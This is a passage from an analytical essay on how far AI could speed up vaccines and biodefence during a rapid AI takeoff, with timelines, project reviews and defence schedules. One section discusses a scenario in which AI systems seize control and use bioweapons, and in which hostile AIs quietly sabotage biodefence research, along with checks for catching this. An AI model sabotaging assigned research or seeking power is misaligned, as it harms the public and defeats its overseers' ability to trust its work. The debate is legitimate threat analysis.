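In the Pfizer-BioNTech calendar, design and document work took 55 of the 326 days, or 17%, on a generous count. These were the 16 days before BioNTech's programme began, 21 days to review and start the first trial (Moderna's figure), and 18 days for the final analysis and review. Doing this work ten times faster would have cut the total to about 277 days, and doing it instantly would have cut it to 271. Perfecting the design step alone would have saved Moderna only two days.

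The table shows what further changes would have done to the same calendar. Each row adds a change to all those above it.

| Change | Total days | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | |
| Design and documents take no time | 271 | AI, and regulators willing to use it |
| A correlate of protection replaces the wait for cases | 271 | Earlier research |
| Safety follow-up takes 14 days instead of 60 | 225 | Regulators |
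| The vaccine candidate and dose are known beforehand | 130 | Prototype vaccines |
| One dose is enough | 109 | The virus and the vaccine |
| The first clinical batch takes 35 days instead of 66 | 78 | Manufacturing |

A correlate of protection saves time only if regulators also shorten the safety follow-up, because that follow-up ran alongside the wait for cases and took slightly longer.

The largest saving, 95 days, comes from already knowing which vaccine to make and how much to give. An AI model that could have picked the best of BioNTech's four candidates and its dose in advance would save far more time than one that wrote regulatory files, but nobody has shown that such a model exists. A 78-day timeline would leave 22 days before day 100 for the reviews that the table treats as instantaneous and for any problems.

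### What AI had done for vaccines by late 2026

South Korea licensed SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine from the company SK bioscience and the University of Washington, in June 2022. CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes it as the first authorised vaccine developed using AI. That overstates AI's role, because the designers relied mainly on software that models the physics of proteins, and before the pandemic they had already designed the particle that carries the antigen. SKYCovione shows that a vaccine partly designed on a computer can be safe for people. But it arrived about a year and a half after the first mRNA vaccines, so it did not shorten the wait for a vaccine.

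DIOSynVax, a University of Cambridge spin-out, uses AI to design antigens (the parts of a pathogen, or imitations of them, that a vaccine shows the immune system) that resemble many related viruses at once. In Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, research leader Jonathan Heeney said the software can search millions of combinations, while a person might compare a few hundred sequences. His team then makes synthetic genes for perhaps the best 10 to 20 antigens and tests each in the laboratory.

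The first human results for the company's coronavirus vaccine came out in June 2026. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, describes a non-randomised study in healthy adults who already had immunity to the COVID-19 virus. Some of their antibodies bound to related coronaviruses, but the researchers acknowledged that the vaccine had not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity," according to pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*. They plan a larger Phase 2 trial. Heeney's claim that the work had made vaccine development "future proof" goes far beyond these results.

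The company was founded in 2017, according to the University of Cambridge's *new universal vaccine technology could protect us future virus outbreaks*, and its first published human results came nine years later. AI may have shortened the search for an antigen, but not yet the total time needed to produce a usable vaccine.

VaxSeer, an AI tool from MIT, helps choose influenza strains for the seasonal vaccine. WHO has to recommend strains about six months before the season because manufacturing takes so long, and the virus can change in the meantime. VaxSeer doesn't shorten those six months, but it may improve the choice of strains. Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues tested it on ten past seasons in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. For the H3N2 type of flu, its choices matched the circulating viruses better than WHO's did in nine of them, judged by laboratory measurements. The outcomes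 of those seasons were already known, but if VaxSeer also works for future seasons, strains chosen six months ahead will be a better match.

Automated laboratories have saved time in a narrower range of work. In 2024, Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero described a system in which software chose enzyme variants, robots made and tested them, and the software used the results to choose the next set. It ran four searches without human decisions between rounds, and each found enzymes that remained stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting versions. Researchers might use a similar system to stabilise a vaccine protein, which would shorten a laboratory step. However, nobody can measure protection against disease in a small tube within hours, the way a robot can measure heat tolerance.

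CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine is the most ambitious of these projects. Wahome explains in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* that it is meant to combine data from outbreaks, laboratory work, trials and manufacturing, then propose vaccine designs within minutes to days instead of months. CEPI wants researchers to be able to ask it which part of a virus to target, or use it to simulate faster ways of making the vaccine. It would start with data from hundreds of studies of high-risk virus families, including the coronaviruses and the family that contains Ebola.

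In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat listed CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine among the initiatives through which language models were already improving vaccine design and disease surveillance. That seems premature. Carter and Olsen wrote in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, a 2026 article for CEPI, that technical development was "just beginning", and the Engine had not shortened any real response. CEPI's *AI projects* describes work to generate data to train the Engine. One such project, described in CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*, uses AI to design antigens against H5N1 bird flu before the virus can spread easily between people.

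Safeguards against misuse could also cause delays. CEPI plans to require stricter checks on users who want access to higher-risk tools. A laboratory that first applied during an outbreak could lose days to these checks, so laboratories would need to register beforehand. Carter and Olsen want clear criteria set in advance, partly so that responsible researchers in poorer countries aren't shut out.

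Other work won't finish for years. A four-year EU-funded project on vaccine design with AI began on 22 October 2026 (PREPAIR-VAC, 2026).

### AI in the 2026 Ebola response

During the Bundibugyo epidemic, officials used AI mainly to analyse the outbreak. Akwagyiram (2026), in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak*, reports that AI helped epidemiologists compare the epidemic with earlier ones and see where cases overlapped with conflict areas, where armed groups might attack contact tracers. WHO's African office had launched an AI-based early warning system in March, with a chatbot for health officials. CEPI's Richard Hatchett told Akwagyiram that "we're kind of learning in real time".

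In September, CEPI committed $3.9 million to three projects that would combine laboratory, genetic and population-movement data into forecasts. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) says the forecasts should also help investigators plan vaccine trials. The forecasts could save time if they lead investigators to places where enough people are likely to fall ill. Such forecasting doesn't depend on advanced AI, although AI may improve it.

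There is no public evidence that any of this led to an earlier trial or vaccine dose. But paperwork accounted for more of the delay than it had for COVID-19, especially for Ervebo, which was already in storage. AI could probably have drafted Ervebo's trial protocol and many of the applications in a few days. It is unclear how much time this would have saved, because committees still had to agree and teams had to reach patients in a conflict zone.

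Testing stored blood was another, cheaper way to save time, because researchers didn't have to vaccinate new volunteers and wait for their antibodies to appear. On day 100 of the emergency, CEPI announced $4.17 million for four research groups to study blood from thousands of people already vaccinated against the Zaire virus. *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026) reports that the groups would look for responses to Bundibugyo virus and expected first results within months. Researchers could have done much of this work years earlier, when each month of delay would have done far less harm.

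### The case for a much larger speed-up

All these results come from AI far less capable than the systems some researchers expect to be built. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei, a former biologist, argues that besides analysing data, such models would plan experiments, invent new methods and direct laboratory robots or human staff, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

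He guesses that this could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, researchers had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general method. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

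Amodei also lists limits that more intelligence cannot easily overcome: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living systems, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have produced results. For this reason he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

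Amodei's argument is most convincing for work that researchers can do in parallel. With enough laboratories and staff, developing 100 prototype vaccines takes about as long as developing the slowest one. If AI supplied the expertise, shortages of animals, equipment and trial volunteers would become the main limits. At ten times the usual speed, a five-year programme would take six months. But his tenfold figure is a guess about the rate of discovery across biology over several years. A single vaccine programme requires a fixed sequence of injections and waiting periods, so it could speed up much less.

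Vaccines that work against a whole virus family would make a bigger difference, because governments could stockpile them before an outbreak. Most of the response time would then be spent on delivery. Amodei expects AI to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable. His prediction does not cover deliberately altered pathogens, which a vaccine based on known viruses might not work against.

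AI could also speed up construction and manufacturing. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would first raise physical output by directing human workers, and that robots could later build factories and more robots. If AI could guide new recruits through each step and notice mistakes, factories might need fewer experienced staff. That would remove one of the main differences between the Marburg and Baltimore plants. Robots could build a country's vaccine factories only after manufacturers had made a large supply of them.

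### Would better vaccines need shorter trials?

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so investigators need large studies to measure small benefits. If AI produced much more effective vaccines, trials could finish sooner. Statistics support part of this. A trial with equal groups needs roughly 90 cases for a 90% chance of showing that a 50% effective vaccine works at all, but only about nine if the vaccine is 95% effective. At the infection rate in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, investigators would have reached nine cases within three days of starting to count.

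However, a better vaccine would not shorten the safety follow-up, because it doesn't make side effects appear sooner. AI might predict some side effects from a vaccine's design, but regulators would need good evidence that its predictions were reliable, and collecting that evidence would itself require trials.

Amodei writes that the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. Moderna had not yet injected its first volunteer two months after China released the virus's sequence. Two months after the first injection, in mid-May 2020, it had early results from a trial of 45 people. Regulators could have accepted such limited evidence without help from AI, but they would have risked approving a weak vaccine such as CureVac's.

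### The case that factories and regulators set the pace

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, want the United States to be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks. They argue that better AI won't be enough, because an antibody designed on a computer must still be tested for safety, approved and made in quantity. A treatment has to attach to its target, avoid harming the patient and be practical to manufacture, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Much of the data that would help AI avoid such failures is scattered, proprietary or missing.

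In the past, better research tools have not made drug development as a whole more productive, which is a reason for caution about AI's effect. Between 1950 and 2012, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years, according to the Belfer Center. That is a fall of roughly 99%, even though computers and laboratory tools improved enormously and made some steps much faster.

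Those figures measure money, not time, and they cover mainly treatments for long-studied diseases, where each new drug has to improve on existing ones. A vaccine for a new virus has no competitor. The COVID-19 programmes showed that companies and regulators can move several times faster than usual when governments take on the financial risk. Amodei would also reply, reasonably, that past tools helped with individual tasks while powerful AI would run the whole research process, but AI that can do this doesn't exist yet.

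Many of the slow steps are rules and contracts, which people can change faster than they can change biology. Feldman and Feldman propose factories that keep ingredients in stock and can switch to emergency production within days. They also want regulators to allow limited use of a new treatment while safety monitoring continues, and the government to rehearse the whole process regularly. These proposals would save time even if AI stopped improving, and they would be more valuable if AI made design almost instantaneous, because manufacturing and approval would then account for a larger share of the delay.

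Trial sites are another example. In October 2026, CEPI announced up to $8.2 million more for a West African network that will keep trained staff and equipment in regular use. Experienced research centres will support smaller sites closer to where outbreaks begin, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026). AI could help these sites choose patients or check data, but it can't replace nurses whom local people already trust.

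### AI available now and AI available only late in a takeoff

The timing of an AI capability matters as much as its power. AI can already help researchers search the literature, propose antigens, draft protocols and interpret sequencing data, which can shorten the time needed to build prototype vaccines and surveillance systems. Researchers could also use it to prepare trial protocols for each virus family that infects people, so that officials could review and approve them before an emergency.

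Other capabilities may come only late in a takeoff, if at all, such as predicting human immune responses well enough to skip early trials, or robots that can build a factory with little human help. A capability that arrives late can speed up only the work that remains. Suppose converting a factory takes seven months, and an AI system that doubles the speed of the work arrives at the end of the sixth. It saves two weeks. Had it been available from the start, it would have saved three and a half months. If nobody had started the conversion before the system arrived, the job would take three and a half months, but the factory would open two and a half to three months later than if work had begun six months earlier.

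Later AI systems will also depend on data that people collect beforehand. To find a correlate of protection, a model needs data from blood samples taken from vaccinated people before some of them fell ill. If researchers store those samples and record failed vaccines as carefully as successful ones, a future system might learn in days what would take researchers years. If they don't, it will have to wait for another outbreak to provide the data.

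## Could biological hardening be finished during a takeoff lasting months?

Biological hardening means building enough defences that a new pathogen, natural or deliberate, could not cause a catastrophe. If a takeoff lasted ten years, governments could do most of the work during it. But Lifland puts a 30% chance on a takeoff lasting less than a year, and nobody has built most of these defences that quickly. People who think it could be done expect AI to speed up the defences as well as the danger.

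### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this argument in July 2025 in a reply to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the story, companies build superhuman AI in 2027. In the worse of its two endings, a single AI system comes to control most of the world, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

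In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that this ending doesn't fit the rest of the story, in which medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029 but people's defences against infection have hardly improved. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to "install a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings".

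He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to immunity in the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut spread 18-fold. A measles case that would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

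These figures are guesses, and the one for air is probably too high. A fourfold cut means preventing 75% of all transmission, including transmission at home. If 30% happens at home and equipment elsewhere prevents 90% of the rest, the cut is only 2.7-fold. The three measures together would then reduce transmission about 12-fold. That would easily stop a disease in which each case infects three others, but each measles case would still infect slightly more than one. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't interfere with each other, but someone who isolates at home after a positive test may still infect their family.

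Buterin doesn't expect people to come through such an attack unharmed. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His argument also requires that the leading AI does not control every local security force, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they need no defences.

He acknowledges that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but argues that the story assumes a far more capable world. The story also leaves about three years between the arrival of superhuman AI and the attack, so even if he is right about the story, he hasn't shown that the same defences could be ready within months.

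### Kokotajlo's and Yudkowsky's objections

Kokotajlo reposted the essay with annotations on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that a rival company with a friendly AI could deploy the countermeasures fast enough. He also suspects real events would be messier than the story, more like a war than a single clean strike.

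He doubts that such a rival would exist. He thinks the leading companies would probably merge with their competitors or drive them out of business, and a six-month lead might be too large to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making it trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

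How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. The leader's AI will be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if AI ability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. This effect weakens Buterin's case for relying on the second-strongest AI, and he described it himself in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

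Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seemed tolerable, because spreading new equipment across the physical world would take everyone years. This is a good answer if the attacker is an AI that needs its own factories and power stations before it can do without people. It is less reassuring if the attackers are a small group of people with a pathogen, because they wouldn't need to build such infrastructure first, while the defenders would still have millions of rooms to equip.

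Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, objected more generally that people rarely build defences ahead of time, even when they can. Some chatbot users had become delusional, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He also pointed out that COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences.

The record of stockpiles and vaccine funding mostly supports Yudkowsky. The United States didn't replace the respirators it used in 2009, and it cancelled its contracts for an H5 influenza vaccine while the virus was spreading in cattle. Smallpox vaccine is an exception, since the country bought enough for everyone when there were no cases of the disease, though it took the attacks of 2001 to prompt the purchase.

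Buterin would rather make everyone harder to hurt than hunt for attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system of mass surveillance. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For airborne disease, the equivalent of body armour is a reusable mask costing $25 to $50, which is much more practical, though few people could wear one all day.

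### If the AIs that design the defences are hostile

Abram Demski, another LessWrong commenter, thought Buterin had overlooked who would develop the new defences. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do the research, and the best of them are allied against people. They could fail to invent a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a version that didn't work. More companies might not help, because they all train their models with similar methods and data.

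Davidson thought people might notice an AI sabotaging biodefence. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts to draw up their own list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether this was sabotage or ordinary bad judgement. Lukas Finnveden thought the check could work if the whole company took it seriously. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI by then.

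The danger of sabotage is much smaller for simple equipment. Anyone with a particle counter can check an air filter in minutes, and a fit test shows whether a respirator leaks. A respirator made in 2026 will also work whether or not the AI systems of 2030 are trustworthy. Checking an AI-designed vaccine takes months of trials, and software that searches sewage for unknown pathogens is even harder to test, because nobody knows in advance everything it should find.

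Most biosecurity plans address human misuse of AI, not an AI trying to kill everyone. Against human misuse, defenders could have powerful, honest AI systems of their own, and the main problem would be time.

### When the deadline would fall

The defences have to be ready by the time someone first becomes able to cause a catastrophe, which could be well before a takeoff ends. If a takeoff lasted 12 months and that ability appeared after four, builders would have four months to finish them.

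*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) explains why the danger might come before the defences. Faster progress in biology brings dangerous knowledge sooner, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. Suppose people would have learned how to make an extinction-level pathogen at some point in the next 100 years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, they will have that knowledge by 2036. According to the essay, AI that could prevent every such attack will probably arrive only later, and would need almost complete control over society to do so. A slower takeoff would lengthen the dangerous interval between the two but leave more time to make the AI itself safe.

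One commenter replied that this assumes AI will speed up biology but not the means of managing its risks. In computer security, defenders who get a new model slightly before attackers can use it to find and fix flaws first. Another commenter thought defence has a natural advantage in computer security but that nobody has shown the same for biology.

More practically, the comparison with software is misleading because nobody can send out a billion air filters in a day, as a company can with a software update. If AI companies gave defenders a few weeks of early access to a powerful biological model, they could finish some designs and paperwork, but they would need a head start of a year or more to finish equipping buildings or factories.

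Governments may also find it hard to tell when the deadline has passed. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* expects dangerous ability to emerge gradually, because a user also has to obtain materials and equipment and overcome practical problems in the laboratory. These obstacles may leave some time between the first dangerous model and the first serious attempt to misuse one. But a government that waits for an unmistakable signal before it starts building defences might never get one.

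### What could be ready after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months

Most build times in the schedule below come from the earlier sections. The last four columns are rough estimates based on those times, not published forecasts. They assume that work starts on the first day of the takeoff with as much money as it can use, that AI does nearly all the planning and paperwork, and that people still do most of the physical work. "Partial" means enough is ready to protect some people or help in some outbreaks.

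| Defence | Build time today | What AI could speed up | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for acting on an alarm, one country | Months | Drafting, exercises | Partial | Partial | Complete | Complete |
| Fan-and-filter boxes for US classrooms | Weeks to months | Ordering, instructions | Partial | Partial | Complete | Complete |
| Tested instructions for protecting homes | About 2 years | Choosing designs, writing | Barely begun | Partial | Complete | Complete |
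| Reusable respirators for 30 million US workers | 11 months to 10 years | Purchasing, factory planning | Barely begun | Partial | Partial | Complete |
| National metagenomic network | 2–4 years | Software, review of alerts | Barely begun | Barely begun | Partial | Complete |
| Cleaner air in essential buildings | 2–5 years | Surveys, design | Barely begun | Barely begun | Partial | Partial |
| Library of prototype vaccines | A few years | Vaccine design, protocols, analysis | Barely begun | Barely begun | Partial | Partial |
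| Vaccine plants for 3 billion doses a month | 7 months to convert one, nearly 3 years to build one | Planning, training, quality checks | Barely begun | Barely begun | Partial | Partial |

On these estimates, no defence would be complete after six months. Cheap, simple defences would be finished first, while vaccines and buildings would still be incomplete after two years.

The respirator estimates use the middle case from the section on stockpiles, in which manufacturers can spare 500,000 masks a month at first and then expand production. That would yield about 2 million masks in three months, 6 million in six and 18 million in 12. If manufacturers could spare 250,000 a month at first, the total after two years would be only 22 million. Governments could ask manufacturers now how many masks they can spare.

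How quickly the vaccine library could be finished depends largely on how long human immune systems take to respond. Even if dozens of prototypes started on the first day and AI designed them instantly, Moderna's pace in 2020 suggests that researchers would have little human data before the fourth month. Any design that performed poorly would have to be revised and tested again. The two-year entry for the metagenomic network is also optimistic, because it uses the low end of the Institute for Progress's estimate for sampling and assumes that AI shortens the work on analysis.

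*The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie's biodefense plan, aims to produce the tested instructions. A randomly chosen group of people should be able to follow them to convert a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials, so that it lets in between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the pathogens outside. He thinks this might be achievable by the end of 2027 for $5 million to $10 million a year. His examples include using household insulation as a filter and a furnace fan to push air through it. Nobody has shown that untrained people could reach that standard, but testing it would cost little.

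Plentiful robots could make every row faster, but in a takeoff lasting months they might arrive too late to build much.

### Adding the response time

A finished defence still has to reach people. Suppose that work on it starts at time *S* and takes a build time of *B*. The outbreak starts at time *O*, the detection delay is *L* and the response time is *R*. People are then protected at

*max(S + B, O + L) + R*.

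Under this formula, the response can begin only when the defence exists and someone has recognised the outbreak. This somewhat overstates the delay when building and responding can overlap.

Suppose an outbreak starts in month 6 of a takeoff, and doctors recognise it six weeks later, as they did in Wuhan. Respirators already in workplaces could protect essential workers within a day or so of the alarm. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would be authorised in about month 11. If enough plants were ready to reach 3 billion doses a month within three months, they would finish making two doses for everyone in about month 18, a year after the outbreak began. Some doses could come sooner, because companies would start production during the trials.

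If governments waited until the alarm to convert the plants, the last doses would be delayed by about another four months. Conversion takes seven months, but much of the work could happen during the trials.

*The four pillars* aims for a surveillance system that would recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it had infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the alarm would have to come by the time about 0.1% of people had been infected. A month is enough time to hand out stored respirators and build filter boxes, but not to develop a vaccine, so an early warning during a takeoff would help a country much more if it had already stored equipment.

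### Whether to wait for better AI

Some of this work is worth postponing. If AI will soon be able to design a good vaccine in a day, designs that now take researchers years will be useful only until then.

The cost of postponing a job depends on how much AI will speed it up. Suppose the job would take *B* months at today's speed, and after *W* months an AI arrives that makes the work *s* times as fast. Someone who starts now finishes after *W + (B − W)/s* months, while someone who waits for the AI finishes after *W + B/s*. Waiting therefore delays the result by only

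*W/s*

months, provided the job would have taken longer than *W* anyway. The speed-ups below are assumptions chosen to show the range:

| Job | Speed-up from AI | Delay from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Designing vaccines for every virus family | 100 times | 4 days |
| Writing trial protocols for every family | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| Building a new vaccine plant | 2 times | 6 months |
| Recording a year of normal sewage data | None | 12 months |

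Waiting makes sense for the first job if the AI is likely to arrive soon, but not for the last. The calculation leaves out the chance that the danger arrives during the year of waiting, when any designs and protocols people had already finished, even poor ones, could be very valuable.

Early spending can also be wasted, as it was on the smallpox vaccine that the United States let expire. A government that buys millions of far-UVC lamps today might later find that filters would have worked better, and it might have to replace the lamps before the takeoff begins.

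Reusable respirators are a safer purchase. They are cheap to store, and *The four pillars* puts their storage life at more than ten years, so buying them several years too early would be a small mistake. Unlike some vaccine research, buying them also doesn't produce knowledge about pathogens that somebody could misuse.

A sensible compromise for lamps is to run the trials now and postpone most purchases. A trial that counts winter infections must run through a winter, however good the AI that analyses it. If the results are good, manufacturers could expand production before governments order lamps for every building.

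Governments might also find it easier to raise money once a takeoff had alarmed them, as they did in 2020. But that money achieved most where trained people and suitable factories already existed, as BioNTech found in Marburg. Legislatures usually pass budgets once a year, and new laws and international agreements often take longer. In a takeoff lasting six months, officials might also have to deal with cyberattacks, job losses and military tension.

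Most of the early work would be useful even without a takeoff. If a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 10%. Masks, factories and trained laboratory staff would help in any such pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that many participants in expert discussions were confident they could already reduce the risk meaningfully, though they were uncertain when the danger would come.

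The case for starting now is therefore strong for anything that is slow to build, lasts a long time and works against many pathogens. It is weakest for software and detailed designs, which AI may soon produce better. People who expect a long takeoff could reasonably postpone more than those who think it might last only months.

### What a partial defence can achieve

Since nothing in the schedule is complete after six months, a short takeoff would leave people with partial defences. These can still buy a lot of time. If each case infects *R* others and each round of infection takes *g* days, the time for an outbreak to grow ten-thousandfold is

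*t = g × log(10,000) / log(R)*.

With rounds of five days, going from 1,000 infections to 10 million takes:

| New infections per case | Time to 10 million infections |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42 days |
| 2 | 66 days |
| 1.5 | 114 days |
| 1.2 | 253 days |

Halving the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5 would delay the 10 millionth infection from day 42 to day 114, though it would not stop this epidemic. Cutting it by a further fifth, to 1.2, would add more than four months. Each reduction adds a longer delay than the one before, so a defence that seems weak by itself may be very useful in combination with others. Moderate air cleaning in half the relevant rooms could lower the reproduction number from 3 to about 2, and masks and fewer meetings might provide the remaining reduction.

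The earliest supplies would do most good if they went to essential workers. *The four pillars* argues that protecting them keeps industry and science running while everyone else stays at home, so that people can make more equipment and develop vaccines. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie similarly argues that cheap measures could protect people until more expensive ones are ready. In the middle respirator case above, manufacturers would in the tenth month have enough masks for 12 million American workers, his lowest figure for the number who are essential.

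Before then, how officials shared out the masks would matter a great deal. Suppose there are enough for a fifth of the workers at five power stations, and each station needs its whole crew. Splitting the masks evenly might keep none of the stations running, but giving them all to one would keep it open. The split between industries matters too, because a hospital can't work for long without electricity and water. Officials would need to know beforehand which crews other services depend on, and AI could help them work this out now.

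Masks alone would not keep these workers safe, because they need somewhere to eat and sleep unmasked and their families could infect them at home. A partial stock of respirators would be more useful alongside air filters in canteens and dormitories. Snyder-Beattie believes other countries could protect their workers as quickly as the United States, at a similar cost per person. That seems optimistic if they all order from the same few factories at once.

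The deterrence Buterin describes makes incomplete defences more valuable, but only against some attackers. An AI or a government with a lot to lose might not risk a failed attack. A group that wanted to cause as much harm as possible might try anyway.

### Several outbreaks at once

Defences that work against any airborne pathogen are the most useful against several outbreaks at once. A respirator that filters out one virus also filters out the other, and extra air changes dilute both. This protection may still not be enough against the more contagious virus, and people would need it for longer if one outbreak outlasted the other.

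Metagenomic sequencing also works fairly well against an attack with more than one pathogen, and Buterin thinks that widespread sequencing would detect such an attack. The machines would need no extra samples, but the experts who check each finding and the officials who have to respond would have more work. Doctors could also mistake two new diseases for one and be slower to learn how to treat either.

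A second pathogen would hamper vaccines more than other defences. Developers would need a separate design and trial for each pathogen, unless one vaccine covered both, and the trials would compete for laboratories, staff and volunteers. Giving everyone in the world two doses against each pathogen would take 32 billion doses. If factories could reach 3 billion doses a month after three months, production would take about 12 months, instead of seven for one pathogen.

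Outbreaks in many places at once would also make it harder for countries to help one another. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, foreign laboratories, manufacturers and donors could concentrate on one region. If every region had an emergency at once, governments might keep supplies at home, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines, leaving each country with only the masks, filters and trained staff it already had.
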